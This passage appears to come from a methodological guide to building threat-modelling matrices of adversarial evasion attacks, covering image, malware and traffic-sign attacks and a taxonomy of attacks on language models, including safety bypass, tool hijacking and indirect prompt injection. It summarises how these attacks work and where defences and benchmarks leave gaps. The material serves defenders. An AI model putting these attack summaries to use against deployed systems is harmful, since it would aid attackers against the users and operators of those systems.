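If every pᵢ is 0.5 and there are five chances, the attacker hides a sign about 3% of the time and makes one appear about 97% of the time. Averaging over frames gives 50% for both. The formulas assume the chances are independent, which is doubtful when the same printed pattern stays in the same light, so the real gap is probably smaller.

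The formulas can also reverse a ranking. SIB has one version that hides signs and another that makes them appear, and the hiding version did better by the usual average over frames. When Wang, Xie and colleagues accounted for memory, the estimated success rates for transfer attacks were 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making one appear.

They didn't test attacks of the second kind on the cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, later did so with patterns resembling logos or graffiti, and reached 97% on two commercial systems. This fits the prediction, although they used a different attack.

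Memory can't explain all the failures, because C1 showed no evidence of it and still resisted all six attacks. The low speed may also have made the sign harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time in each second, the formula gives a 10% chance of hiding the sign for 22 seconds and a 66% chance of hiding it for 4 seconds.

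Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every such car from five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands.

### Inferred and tested records

A matrix often has to include attacks that nobody has tried on the system in question, and the rule is to mark these records "inferred" until someone tests them there. The car tests show why this matters whether an attack's published success rate is high or low. FTE had the highest success rate in the original papers but failed on every car. RP₂ had the lowest, but when prepared on Faster R-CNN, it hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs.

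The rule also applies when only part of the target changes. A detector with a tracker is a different target from the same detector alone, and C2's results show that success with one sign doesn't carry over to another. The coder should leave the original record unchanged and create a linked one for the new target. If the attack fails in a test on the new target, the coder marks the new record "tested" and enters the failure as its result.

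The table shows how this works for RP₂.

| Field | Original paper | C2 | A car that nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target (axis)** | Images or video | Images or video | Images or video |
| **Component** | Object detector | Complete sign-recognition system | Complete sign-recognition system |
| **Surrounding steps** | None | Memory of sign locations | Not stated |
| **Error wanted** | False negative: stop sign missed | False negative: stop sign not displayed | False negative: stop sign not displayed |
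| **Status** | Tested | Tested | Inferred from the other two records |
| **Result** | 18.9% in transfer | 3 of 3 runs with Faster R-CNN as surrogate; 0 of 3 with YOLO v5 | None |

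## Collecting papers and placing attacks in cells

Coding a single attack takes a few minutes once every field has a definition. A whole matrix also depends on which papers the builder reads, what counts as a separate attack, and whether a second person would put each attack in the same cell. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Write down which papers and attacks to include.
2. Search for papers.
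3. Screen them by title and abstract, then by full text.
4. Split each paper into records.
5. Merge records that describe the same attack under different names.
6. Code each record on every axis.
7. Ask a second person to code a sample without seeing the first set of codes.
8. Measure how often the two coders agree, and clarify the definitions where they don't.

Step 8 often leads back to step 6, because a clearer definition can change codes that nobody had questioned.

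### Inclusion rules and searching

The builder sets the rules for including papers before starting the search, so that they can't be changed to keep a favourite paper. For an evasion matrix, a paper might qualify if it describes an attack on a trained model through its inputs, tests the attack at least once and gives enough detail to code the attack on each axis.

Exclusions need as much care as inclusions. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, built the largest recent matrix from 932 papers on attacks against large language models. They left out defences, attacks on training, measures of success and umbrella terms such as "adversarial attacks". They also left out ingredients, such as a cipher, unless a paper presented one as an attack. Without the rule on umbrella terms, "gradient-based attack" could be listed beside PGD as if it were a separate technique.

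A keyword search misses papers that use an unexpected name, so the builder should also check the reference lists of recent surveys and the papers that cite well-known attacks. The builder should leave one survey out of the search as a test, then count how many of the relevant papers in its reference list the search found. The search is probably good enough if it found 18 of 20, but it needs more work if it found only 8.

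During screening, a one-line reason for each rejection lets someone else check the decision. It also saves rereading the paper if the rules change.

### One attack, many names

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) extended the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They won a 2017 competition with the extended method, but in the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues, the winning team calls the original method the "basic iterative method". Serban and colleagues list the original method as "BI" and PGD as "Madry".

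Papers on language models also name attacks inconsistently. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) across 376 papers and 11 names for AutoDAN across 259, so treating each name as a separate attack would count GCG 29 times.

Merging names too readily treats distinct techniques as one. Iyer and colleagues curated more than 50 clusters of variant names by hand. Their rules forbid merging a category with the techniques in it, or merging techniques that share a name but work differently.

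Closely related algorithms are harder to judge. MI-FGSM, the attack by Dong and colleagues, adds momentum, so each step follows a running total of the gradients so far instead of the latest one alone. If the weight on earlier gradients is zero, MI-FGSM is identical to I-FGSM. But MI-FGSM transfers much better to other networks. With the image network Inception v3 as the surrogate, both attacks fooled the surrogate 100% of the time. On three other undefended networks, I-FGSM succeeded 16.2% to 22.8% of the time and MI-FGSM 35.6% to 48.8%.

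A defender whose parameters are secret needs to see that difference, so the two should stay separate. A workable rule is to merge names that refer to the same algorithm under the same assumptions, and to keep a variant separate if its changes affect the results. Each record can list the other names in an alias field.

### Coding five attacks

PGD is easy to classify because it needs the target's parameters and stays within a norm bound. The paper by Mądry and colleagues yields five records, two for white-box attacks and three for transfer attacks, so they go in two cells.

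The Square Attack needs the model's scores. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) presents an L2 and an L∞ version and tests both targeted and untargeted attacks. These could be entered as four or more records, but they all belong in one cell because norm and goal are fields of each record, not axes of the matrix.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) presents an attack that needs only labels and covers both norms and both goals. The attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes the error, so the coder should enter the norm and "minimised" as the bound instead of inventing a budget.

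The two papers on query attacks also classify transfer attacks differently. Chen and colleagues call them a type of decision-based attack, like their own. Andriushchenko and colleagues treat them as a different and more permissive threat model, because the attacker already has a model similar to the target. Whatever a paper calls the attack, the coder should follow the matrix's definitions and place an attacker who gets no answers from the target under "no replies".

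MI-FGSM needs two records in the matrix. Dong and colleagues wanted to fool a model without querying it, and their surrogates and targets were all ImageNet models, so the transfer results belong under "no replies, with training data". The 100% success rate on the surrogate belongs under "parameters". Serban and colleagues code the attack as white-box and untargeted only, although Dong and colleagues also report transfer results and a targeted version. If a builder copied that code, the attack would be missing from the rows that apply to a company with secret parameters.

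*Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) presents GAMMA, which alters malicious Windows files by adding content from harmless programs. The added content never runs, so the entry for how the malware's function was checked is "follows from the method". The change is discrete. The paper yields at least three records, for an attacker who sees scores, one who sees only labels, and one who prepares files against one detector and sends them to commercial antivirus programs.

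The third attacker belongs under "no replies, without training data". The attack didn't use the antivirus verdicts, which the researchers used only to measure the result. The average number of antivirus programs that detected a file fell from 46.56 to 34.50 out of 70. Random additions reduced it to 40.80, almost half of that drop, so a coder who credits the whole drop to optimisation would overstate optimisation's effect.

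### A hard case: the adversarial patch

The sixth attack, from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), is a patch designed to make a classifier report a chosen object, such as a toaster, wherever the patch appears in a picture. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which presents a defence against patches, describes this attack as white-box. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), describes it as both white-box and black-box.

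The original paper contains several tests:

| Test | Access | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital patch, tested on the models used to design it** | Parameters | Patch |
| **Digital patch designed on four models, tested on a fifth** | No replies, with training data | Patch |
| **Printed patch, tested on one of the models used to design it** | Parameters | Physical object |
| **Printed patch, tested on another company's image-recognition app** | No replies, training data not stated | Physical object |

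The patch worked in both settings, as the review states, but the white-box label leaves out the second and fourth tests. Splitting the paper into one record per test resolves the disagreement, because each test has only one level of access.

Brown and colleagues report some success against the app when the patch filled a large part of the image, but they don't say what data the app's developers used. The coder therefore can't choose between the two "no replies" levels and should list the record below the grid.

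To disguise the patch, Brown and colleagues used a norm to limit how far it could differ from an innocent-looking pattern. The record still doesn't belong under "norm-bounded", because this doesn't limit how far the altered photograph can differ from the original.

The table below places the six papers in the matrix according to these decisions. It omits the columns for transformations and for inputs with no original because they are empty.

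| Access | Norm-bounded | Patch | Physical object | Discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parameters** | PGD on the target; MI-FGSM on its surrogate | Digital patch on known models | Printed patch on a known model | |
| **Scores** | Square Attack | | | GAMMA with scores |
| **Labels** | HopSkipJumpAttack | | | GAMMA with labels |
| **No replies, with training data** | PGD through a surrogate; MI-FGSM in transfer | Digital patch on a fifth model | | |
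| **No replies, without training data** | | | | GAMMA on commercial antivirus |

The six papers occupy ten of the 30 cells because some papers have more than one code. All the entries except GAMMA concern image classifiers, so a builder who needs the target axis would move GAMMA to a separate sheet for attacks on files.

### Cohen's kappa

A second coder shows whether other people can apply the definitions. Suppose two coders sort 50 black-box records by whether the attacker gets replies from the target:

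| | Second coder: replies | Second coder: no replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: replies** | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| **First coder: no replies** | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| **Total** | 28 | 22 | 50 |

They agree on 24 + 16 = 40 records, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.80. Some of this would happen by luck. The first coder chose "replies" for 60% of the records and the second for 56%. Two people choosing at random at those rates would agree with probability

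pₑ = 0.60 × 0.56 + 0.40 × 0.44 = 0.512

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement the coders achieved:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa is most useful when one value is much more common than the others. Suppose each coder marks 45 of the 50 records as untargeted and five as targeted, but they choose a different five. They agree on 40 records, or 80%, even though they agree on no targeted attacks. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11.

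The builder should calculate kappa before the coders discuss their differences, and then check where they disagreed. In the table, the first coder marked six records "replies" and the second marked them "no replies". If most of these are attacks that train a surrogate on the target's answers, the second coder probably overlooked the rule that such answers count as replies, and an example in the definition would help.

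### From 932 papers to 507 classes

Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks published their matrix in May 2026. They took their papers from Promptfoo's public database of research on language-model security. They then used Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack that works through the inputs of a deployed model, and to record whether each paper had introduced the attack it mentioned. About 18% of the mentions came from the paper that introduced the attack.

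Sixty-nine papers contained no such attack. The other 863 contained 6,366 mentions, which were merged into 2,521 attack groups. The researchers designed a tree with 507 leaves, its most specific classes. Gemini assigned 95.2% of the groups by comparing descriptions, and the rest were assigned by matching names. Of all the groups, 2,360 fitted a leaf. The researchers reviewed the other 161 and dropped them.

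Sixty leaves contain ten or more techniques each, and the largest, for adversarial perturbations of images, contains 126. A team worried about image attacks would have to divide that leaf by access and budget before using it.

### Rows from STRIDE

The matrix is separate from the tree. Its four rows are attacker goals drawn from STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat. Microsoft's *The Threats To Our Products* recommended that the company's product teams use STRIDE at the design stage. Threat modellers go through a system diagram and ask which of the six threats apply to each part. Microsoft found that this worked much better than asking people to brainstorm.

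| STRIDE threat | Meaning | What it violates | Row in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spoofing** | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | None |
| **Tampering** | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity | Safety and alignment bypass |
| **Repudiation** | Denying an action | Non-repudiation | None |
| **Information disclosure** | Showing information to someone who shouldn't see it | Confidentiality | Information exfiltration |
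| **Denial of service** | Making a system unavailable, for example by overwhelming it | Availability | Service disruption |
| **Elevation of privilege** | Gaining permissions one shouldn't have | Authorisation | System and tool hijacking |

Iyer and colleagues omit spoofing and repudiation because they consider them inapplicable to attacks on a deployed model. That may be reasonable for language models, but a general evasion matrix would need a row for spoofing, which would cover a thief who gets a face-recognition system to accept them as the phone's owner. "Tampering" is also a loose fit for getting a model to produce forbidden text, since the attacker doesn't have to change any stored data or code.

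Coders are most likely to confuse the safety bypass and hijacking rows, so a written rule separates them. An attack is a safety bypass if it succeeds when the model produces harmful text, and hijacking if the model has to take an action, such as calling a tool or writing a file. The two need different defences, with content filters for safety bypasses and access controls for hijacking.

Each of the six columns represents a defence that attacks get past, such as input filters or safety training. The matrix has no axis for the attacker's access, so a team can't tell from an attack's cell whether the attack requires the model's parameters.

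The numbers below are leaves. H, I and A mark cells covered by the benchmarks HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, respectively. An asterisk means partial coverage.

| | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety and alignment bypass** | 78 (H*) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H*) | 0 | 13 |
| **System and tool hijacking** | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
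| **Information exfiltration** | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| **Service disruption** | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

### Checking the language model's work

Experts reviewed 200 of Gemini's classifications and judged 184 of them (92.0%) correct. Twelve of the 16 errors were in the right branch of the tree but on the wrong leaf. Two were in the wrong category, and two weren't attacks. Accuracy was lowest for information disclosure, where 11 of 15 were correct.

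The 92.0% figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. Two experts independently coded 115 attacks, and one accepted 92% of Gemini's answers while the other accepted 72%. In 29 of their 34 disagreements, one expert accepted Gemini's leaf and the other wanted a more specific leaf nearby.

Iyer and colleagues also had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, classify the 200 attacks again with the same instructions.

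| Level | Number of classes | Agreement between experts | Kappa for experts | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaf** | 507 | 70.4% | 0.70 | 63.0% |
| **Cell** | 24 | 86.1% | 0.84 | 80.5% |
| **Row** | 4 | 93.9% | Not reported | 94.5% |

Kappa is almost the same as percentage agreement for leaves, because two people choosing among 507 classes would rarely agree by chance. For cells, the published figures imply chance agreement of roughly 13%. Both experts were reviewing Gemini's answers, so they probably agreed more often than they would have if they had coded blind.

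In 28 of the 39 cases where the two models chose different cells, they differed only in the column. They most often disagreed over whether an attack relied on persuasion or obfuscation. Anyone who adopts this matrix should therefore start by tightening the column definitions.

An expert checked extraction separately, because an attack missed at that step can't be classified. The expert read 13 papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to understand. Gemini had extracted 76 of them, a recall of 89.4%, and had invented no attacks. For eight of the papers, the expert saw Gemini's list first, which may have made omissions harder to notice.

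If extraction and classification errors are independent, as the results suggest, the process finds and correctly classifies about 82% (0.894 × 0.920) of the attacks described in a paper. All nine omissions were lesser-known attacks, which a threat modeller is least likely to think of unaided. Missing one mention of a famous attack hardly matters, because famous attacks appear in many papers.

The record of who invented each attack is less reliable. In a check of 100 attributions, 72 were correct, 14 were ambiguous and 14 were wrong, so anyone using the data should find the original paper before citing an attribution.

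### Benchmarks in six of 24 cells

The three main benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or four if we exclude the two that HarmBench covers only partially. Three other benchmarks add no new cells. None of the six benchmarks tests anything in the service-disruption row or the model-internals column.

The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves, or about 81%. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have studied a topic rather than how dangerous it is. That is fair, but counting cells assumes that all 24 are equally important, and this assumption is no better supported.

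Two details in the audit are wrong or inconsistent. Iyer and colleagues write that the three benchmarks have no cells in common, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two. Only HarmBench shares none with the others. One of the shared cells, information exfiltration by indirect injection, has no leaves, and they describe it as absent from the literature, but InjecAgent alone has 32 × 17 = 544 test cases there.

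The inconsistency probably arose because the researchers placed attacks by looking up their leaves, but placed the two agent benchmarks directly by mechanism and goal. Using the same method for both would have exposed the missing leaf.

### Missing papers and invented leaves

The database that supplied the papers doesn't publish its selection criteria, so Iyer and colleagues tested it against an independent survey of attacks on AI agents. The survey cited 26 papers that should have qualified, and only eight of them (30.8%) were in the collection.

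They reply that the techniques in all 18 missing papers are in the tree because other papers in the collection cite them. This suggests that the tree isn't missing whole classes of attack, but very broad leaves can hold almost any technique. It also doesn't help a threat modeller who needs to know what access an attack required or how well it worked, since a paper that only cites the attack may not include those details. The test used one survey of a fast-growing area, so coverage of older topics could be better.

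A bias towards popular topics would make neglected topics' share of the collection smaller than their real share of the literature, so the matrix would overstate how neglected they are. Iyer and colleagues also argue the reverse, that such a bias would strengthen their case because neglected topics would be even more neglected than they report. The benchmark audit avoids this bias because the researchers worked from the benchmarks' own documentation.

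A different weakness of the tree is that no paper in the collection mentions the attacks in 106 of its 507 leaves. The researchers added these leaves themselves, from other security literature or by reasoning about possible threats. They defend the added leaves as placeholders for future research and state that only the other 401 have an attack from the collection.

Placeholders are useful to a threat modeller, who has to consider attacks that nobody has published. But the matrix counts all 507 leaves together, so a reader can't see how many in a given cell are based on a paper. Marking the 106 placeholders as "inferred", like any other untested record, would solve this.

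## Interpreting full and empty cells

Iyer and colleagues treated cells without a benchmark as gaps in testing. A cell without any attack is harder to interpret because it can be empty for at least four reasons, only one of which is that nobody has tried the attack.

### Four reasons for an empty cell

A cell may be empty because the combination is impossible. A patch, for example, can't be used against a component that receives only sound, text or files. In the 150-cell grid, this rules out three targets at all five levels of access, or 15 cells. The builder should mark them "not applicable" so that nobody counts them as gaps.

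The attack may exist under another name. Several groups have studied attackers whose surrogate model was trained on data unlike the target's. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) calls this the "cross-domain" setting, while Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, call it "strict" black-box transfer. *Q-FAKER* (2025), an attack on text classifiers, uses "hard black-box", and Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DifAttack++*, use "open-set". The full title of *DifAttack++* also contains "cross-domain", but there the domains are unaltered images and adversarial examples. A builder who searches for only one of these terms will miss most of the papers.

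A weaker attacker's method may already cover an empty cell. In the table of six papers, the patch column is empty for attackers who see scores or labels. But Brown and colleagues designed a patch on four models and used it on a fifth without seeing any of that model's outputs. An attacker who has similar surrogate models and also sees scores can use the same patch and ignore the scores.

The last possibility is that nobody has tried the attack, or that someone tried it, failed and didn't publish. The builder can settle on this explanation only after checking the other three.

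### A table with 12 empty cells

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They searched the main security, machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2014 to 2023, then followed references and citations. Their table has four axes:

- query access: whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final input
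- feedback: whether the target returns only a label, the scores of the k most likely labels ("top-k"), or all the scores
- quality of data: whether the attacker's data overlaps completely, partly or not at all with the kind of data that the target learned from
- quantity of data: whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model

Feedback applies only to attackers who can make queries, so the first two axes together give four columns. The numbers below are counts of the works that Suya and colleagues list in each cell. Some works appear in more than one cell.

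| Overlap with the target's data | Quantity | No queries | Labels | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Little or no data | 14 | 22 | 1 | 27 |
| **None** | Plenty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| **Partial** | Little or no data | 4 | Empty | Empty | 1 |
| **Partial** | Plenty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| **Complete** | Little or no data | 60 | 6 | Empty | 19 |
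| **Complete** | Plenty | 16 | 2 | Empty | 4 |

Eight of the 12 empty cells are for attackers with plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic situation. Anyone can collect many vaguely similar images from the internet, but few attackers can get images from the same source as a company's private training data. Someone attacking a medical image classifier, for instance, could use ImageNet.

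The top-k column is also nearly empty, although many commercial services return only the top k scores. Google's image-labelling service has tens of thousands of possible labels, so a score for each would be of little use to customers. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) also describes top-k scores as common in computer-vision services. The five-level access axis would group top-k and complete scores under "scores", so a builder who wants to separate them needs an extra field for how many scores the target returns.

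Two coding rules affect where attacks appear. Attacks that use no data have no data quality to record, so Suya and colleagues put them in the first row for convenience. When an attacker uses a ready-made surrogate, they record the quantity as "little or no data" and base the overlap on the surrogate's training data. The second rule helps explain why one cell holds 60 works, most of which use a downloaded ImageNet model to attack another ImageNet model.

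### Why a full cell may show fashion

The crowded cell is convenient for researchers because they can download both models, avoid collecting data or paying for queries, and compare their results with dozens of earlier papers. Suya and colleagues point out that ready-made surrogates may not exist in other domains, especially those where security matters most. They also concede that image classification is not a security-critical application.

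The number of papers doesn't rise with the attacker's strength either. The table lists 22 works for attackers who see labels and have no useful data, but only eight for those who see labels and have data like the target's, even though the second group can do everything the first can. A defender who ranked threats by the number of papers would wrongly place the weaker attackers above the stronger ones.

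High success rates in a full cell can also reflect easy tests. When Suya and colleagues ran the untargeted Square Attack on the image network Inception v3, the first query succeeded for about 35% of the images, even though the attack had received no replies and had only added a random pattern. Nearly all transfer attacks succeed against undefended models if the perturbation budget is large enough, but some fell below 60% when Suya and colleagues halved it to 8/255. Against a model with adversarial training, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. The targeted, small-budget and defended tests are therefore the most useful to read first in a full cell.

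### A top-k attack that loses to a label-only attack

Suya and colleagues tested whether methods from a full column would work in the top-k column. They chose targeted attacks on a service that returns only the top label and its score. This setting is awkward for the attacker, who can't see the score of the chosen wrong label while another label is on top. Untargeted attacks mostly avoid this problem because many need only the score of the correct label, which stays on top until the attack succeeds.

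The only existing top-k attack, a version of natural evolution strategies (NES), starts from a real image with the chosen label and moves gradually towards the original image while keeping the chosen label among those returned. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to work the same way and allowed each attack 100,000 queries. Their version clearly beat the NES attack as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than both over most of the query range.

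They also report success rates of about 20% for the best label-only attack at 10,000 queries and over 30% for their adapted attack. The second rate is given without a query count, so these figures don't contradict the result.

An attacker who sees the top score can always ignore it and run SignFlip. In general, if access A dominates access B, meaning that A provides everything B does, then for the same number of queries

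best success rate with A ≥ best success rate with B

The best possible top-k attack must therefore succeed at least 20% of the time at 10,000 queries in this test. It could succeed far more often, since attacks that use every score almost always succeed with that many queries. The nearly empty column shows only that researchers don't know how well top-k attacks can work.

The same reasoning applies to the attacker's data. All four cells in the first row of the table contain attacks, which need either no data or a surrogate unrelated to the target. An attacker in any of the 12 empty cells can use the attacks at the top of the same column, so none of these cells is safe. A defender should fill each empty cell with the attacks from the top of its column, mark them "inferred", and treat their success rates as a minimum.

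### Older attacks with the same access

Papers often compare a new attack with an older one that has less access. For example, ODS-RGF uses the target's scores and four surrogates, and in the paper that introduced it, it needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates by first submitting adversarial examples made on them, then running the Square Attack only on the images for which these examples had failed. They called the combination Hybrid-Square.

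| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Square Attack** | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| **ODS-RGF** | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| **Hybrid-Square** | Yes | 100% | 117 |

With equal access, the older method needed less than a tenth as many queries as the newer one. The idea of trying transfer first comes from work by Suya that predates ODS-RGF. The experiment covers only one claimed advance, so it doesn't show how many others would disappear. But a coder can easily guard against the problem by recording the baseline's access as well as the new attack's, including any training data or labels shared with the target. Jalwana and colleagues found such sharing to be common in tests of transfer attacks.

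Computing time can change a ranking too. Researchers usually give each transfer attack the same number of steps, although an attacker cares more about how long the attack takes. In targeted tests by Suya and colleagues, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 steps, but it was nearly twice as fast and did better when both attacks had 30 minutes per batch of images. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% once it ran long enough. A low rate in a cell may therefore mean the researchers stopped the attack too soon.

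### Attacks that belong in the empty cells

Some of the 12 cells were not really empty in 2023. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used about 1.2 million ImageNet images to train a generator, a network that turns any image into an adversarial example in one pass. They then used it to attack classifiers for house numbers, birds, cars and aircraft without querying them. The generator disrupts a middle layer of the surrogate, where networks tend to detect general features, so the target's labels don't have to match the surrogate's.

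This attacker has plenty of data that overlaps little with the target's. Suya and colleagues list the attack under "little or no data" because, they argue, attacks with a ready-made surrogate use no further data. This one does use further data. An even earlier generator, described in the review by Wang, Ge and colleagues, was trained on paintings or cartoons and used to attack ImageNet models. The table also lists the paper by Inkawhich and colleagues only under complete overlap, although they tested targets whose training data didn't overlap with the surrogate's. Recording each test separately would have put the paper in both places.

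Two later attacks of this kind, *FACL-Attack* (2024) and *AIM* (2025), also include tests of generators on unfamiliar types of data. For *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) trained 40 generators on ImageNet, each designed to disrupt a different feature in the surrogate. In tests on other types of data, the target's accuracy was 40.9% after one attempt per image, 18.0% after ten and 12.4% after 40. An attacker who needs to know which attempt worked must see the target's labels, so the results for ten and 40 attempts belong in the "labels" column.

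Targeted attacks without queries are much less advanced. In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) found that earlier "cross-domain" targeted attacks had relied on a surrogate trained on the supposedly unknown target data. A coder who relied on the "cross-domain" label would have filled an empty cell with attacks that belong under complete overlap. Their attack doesn't use the target's data in training, but the attacker must supply an example image of the wrong class they want the classifier to predict. It succeeded between 4.8% and 21.1% of the time on classifiers for birds, aircraft and cars.

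These rates are low but well above those of the two earlier methods Gonçalves and colleagues tested, which stayed below 2%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the new attack reached only 9% to 13%. An attack that made the model give the same answer for every image would score 10% on this measure, because they average over all possible target labels. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weak evidence that the attacker can choose the label.

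Two other papers combine plentiful but dissimilar data with queries. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained DifAttack++ on ImageNet, then used query scores to attack CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on photographs of food and everyday objects. They excluded 131 object categories that also appear in ImageNet. But CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web, which probably include many similar pictures, so "partial overlap" is a safer code than "none".

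*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi et al., 2026) covers both score access and label access. The attacker computes gradients on a surrogate model, learns which directions are common among them, and restricts the random steps of an existing query attack to those directions. In one test, the attacker has pictures of faces and the target classifies birds.

The theoretical argument is that, close to a given image, the useful directions are combinations of one gradient per label. A model with 1,000 labels so has at most 1,000 independent useful directions, while an image may have 150,528 values. But these directions can differ between images, so the argument doesn't guarantee that directions learned from faces will help with birds. That part of the claim depends on the experiments, in which the restricted attacks did better than the originals.

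These papers provide candidates for six of the 12 cells, namely those for plentiful data with partial or no overlap in the columns for no queries, labels and all scores. They don't fill any of the five empty top-k cells. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) doesn't belong in a top-k cell because its attacker sees every score. The "Top-K" in its full title refers to the attacker's goal, which is to push the correct labels out of the model's K most likely answers or replace those answers with chosen ones.

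### Building attacks from parts

Assion and colleagues offer a way to propose attacks for cells that are still empty. Their "attack generator" is a method for designing attacks and has nothing to do with the generator networks above. It treats an attack as an optimisation problem plus a search method. They demonstrate it on an attack by Metzen and colleagues against segmentation models, which looks for one perturbation d that works on many street scenes:

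minimise (1/N) · Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + d), tᵢ), with the L∞ size of d at most ε

Here N is the number of images and tᵢ is the false scene the attacker wants for image xᵢ. The search method is gradient descent. Replacing any part of this attack gives a different attack, but only some replacements move it to another cell.

| Part | Original | Replacement | Effect in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False scene** | Pedestrians removed | Pedestrians enlarged | Same cell, different error wanted |
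| **Images** | Whole training set | One image | Same cell, different scope |
| **Limit on the change** | L∞ budget | Penalty for uneven shifts of pixels | From norm-bounded to transformation |
| **Search method** | Gradient descent | Random search using scores | From parameters to scores |

Assion and colleagues tried two modified attacks on ICNet, a segmentation network they had trained themselves. The first kept the L∞ limit but changed the target to a scene with larger pedestrians. The second removed the pedestrians by shifting pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. To keep the shifts smooth, they added a penalty that grows when neighbouring pixels move by different amounts. The second attack fits the cell for parameters and transformations, which was empty in the table of six papers.

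Both experiments were small. Each attack used a single image, so neither tested whether one perturbation would work on many scenes. Assion and colleagues show sample results but don't report success rates. They also used gradient descent in both experiments, so they didn't test replacing it, which is the change that would matter most to a defender who keeps the model's parameters secret.

A builder could use the same method to devise an attack for the empty cell that combines scores with patches, starting from the patch attack by Brown and colleagues and replacing its gradients with random search. This might take too many queries to be practical, though. If the search tests each version of the patch on 100 images and needs 1,000 versions, it makes 100,000 queries, which the service's owner could well notice.

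Many other combinations won't work. Assion and colleagues list four kinds of wrong output, three scopes, four ways of keeping the change inconspicuous and three search methods, which gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 combinations, but they claim only that compatible parts can be combined. Gradient descent, for example, needs the target's parameters or a surrogate model.

Parts that seem compatible can also fail together. When Suya and colleagues put the Square Attack's search into the NES top-k attack, the NES rule for when to move closer to the original image made the attack less effective, so they had to design a new rule. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report that query attacks guided by a surrogate's gradients are much less effective when the surrogate and the target have different labels. The matrix should therefore list a recombined attack as "inferred".

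## From cells to evasion scenarios

A completed matrix doesn't describe any particular system. Most of its cells will be irrelevant to a given product, and to find the relevant ones a team needs facts that papers on attacks don't contain, such as where files enter, which models process them and what happens after a model makes a mistake. The team can combine these facts with the matrix in six steps:

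1. Draw the system and its data flows.
2. List each model in the drawing and everything that depends on its output.
3. For each model, write down what an attacker can learn about it, what they can change in its input and what they would gain from an error.
4. Strike out the cells that conflict with these facts.
5. Use dominance to restore attacks that need less knowledge than the attacker has.
6. Write each remaining attack as a scenario.

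### From the drawing to the cells

The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a paper on applications built on language models, lists the four kinds of element in any such diagram: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. In an email service, the sender is an external entity, the spam filter is a process, a mailbox is a data store and the arrows between them are data flows. A model is also a process, so the arrows leaving it lead to the parts of the system that depend on its output.

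Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, mark each component in their diagram to show whether the literature contains an attack on it and whether a stable open-source tool can carry out that attack. They test only the components for which such a tool exists. A threat modeller should keep the other components on the list, with their scenarios marked "inferred", because a tool may appear later.

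A team needs to do the first three steps only once. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) argues for starting from the system in this way. It describes the use of ATLAS as starting from one attack and asking how someone could carry it out on the product. A team that works like this has to go through the product again for every new attack.

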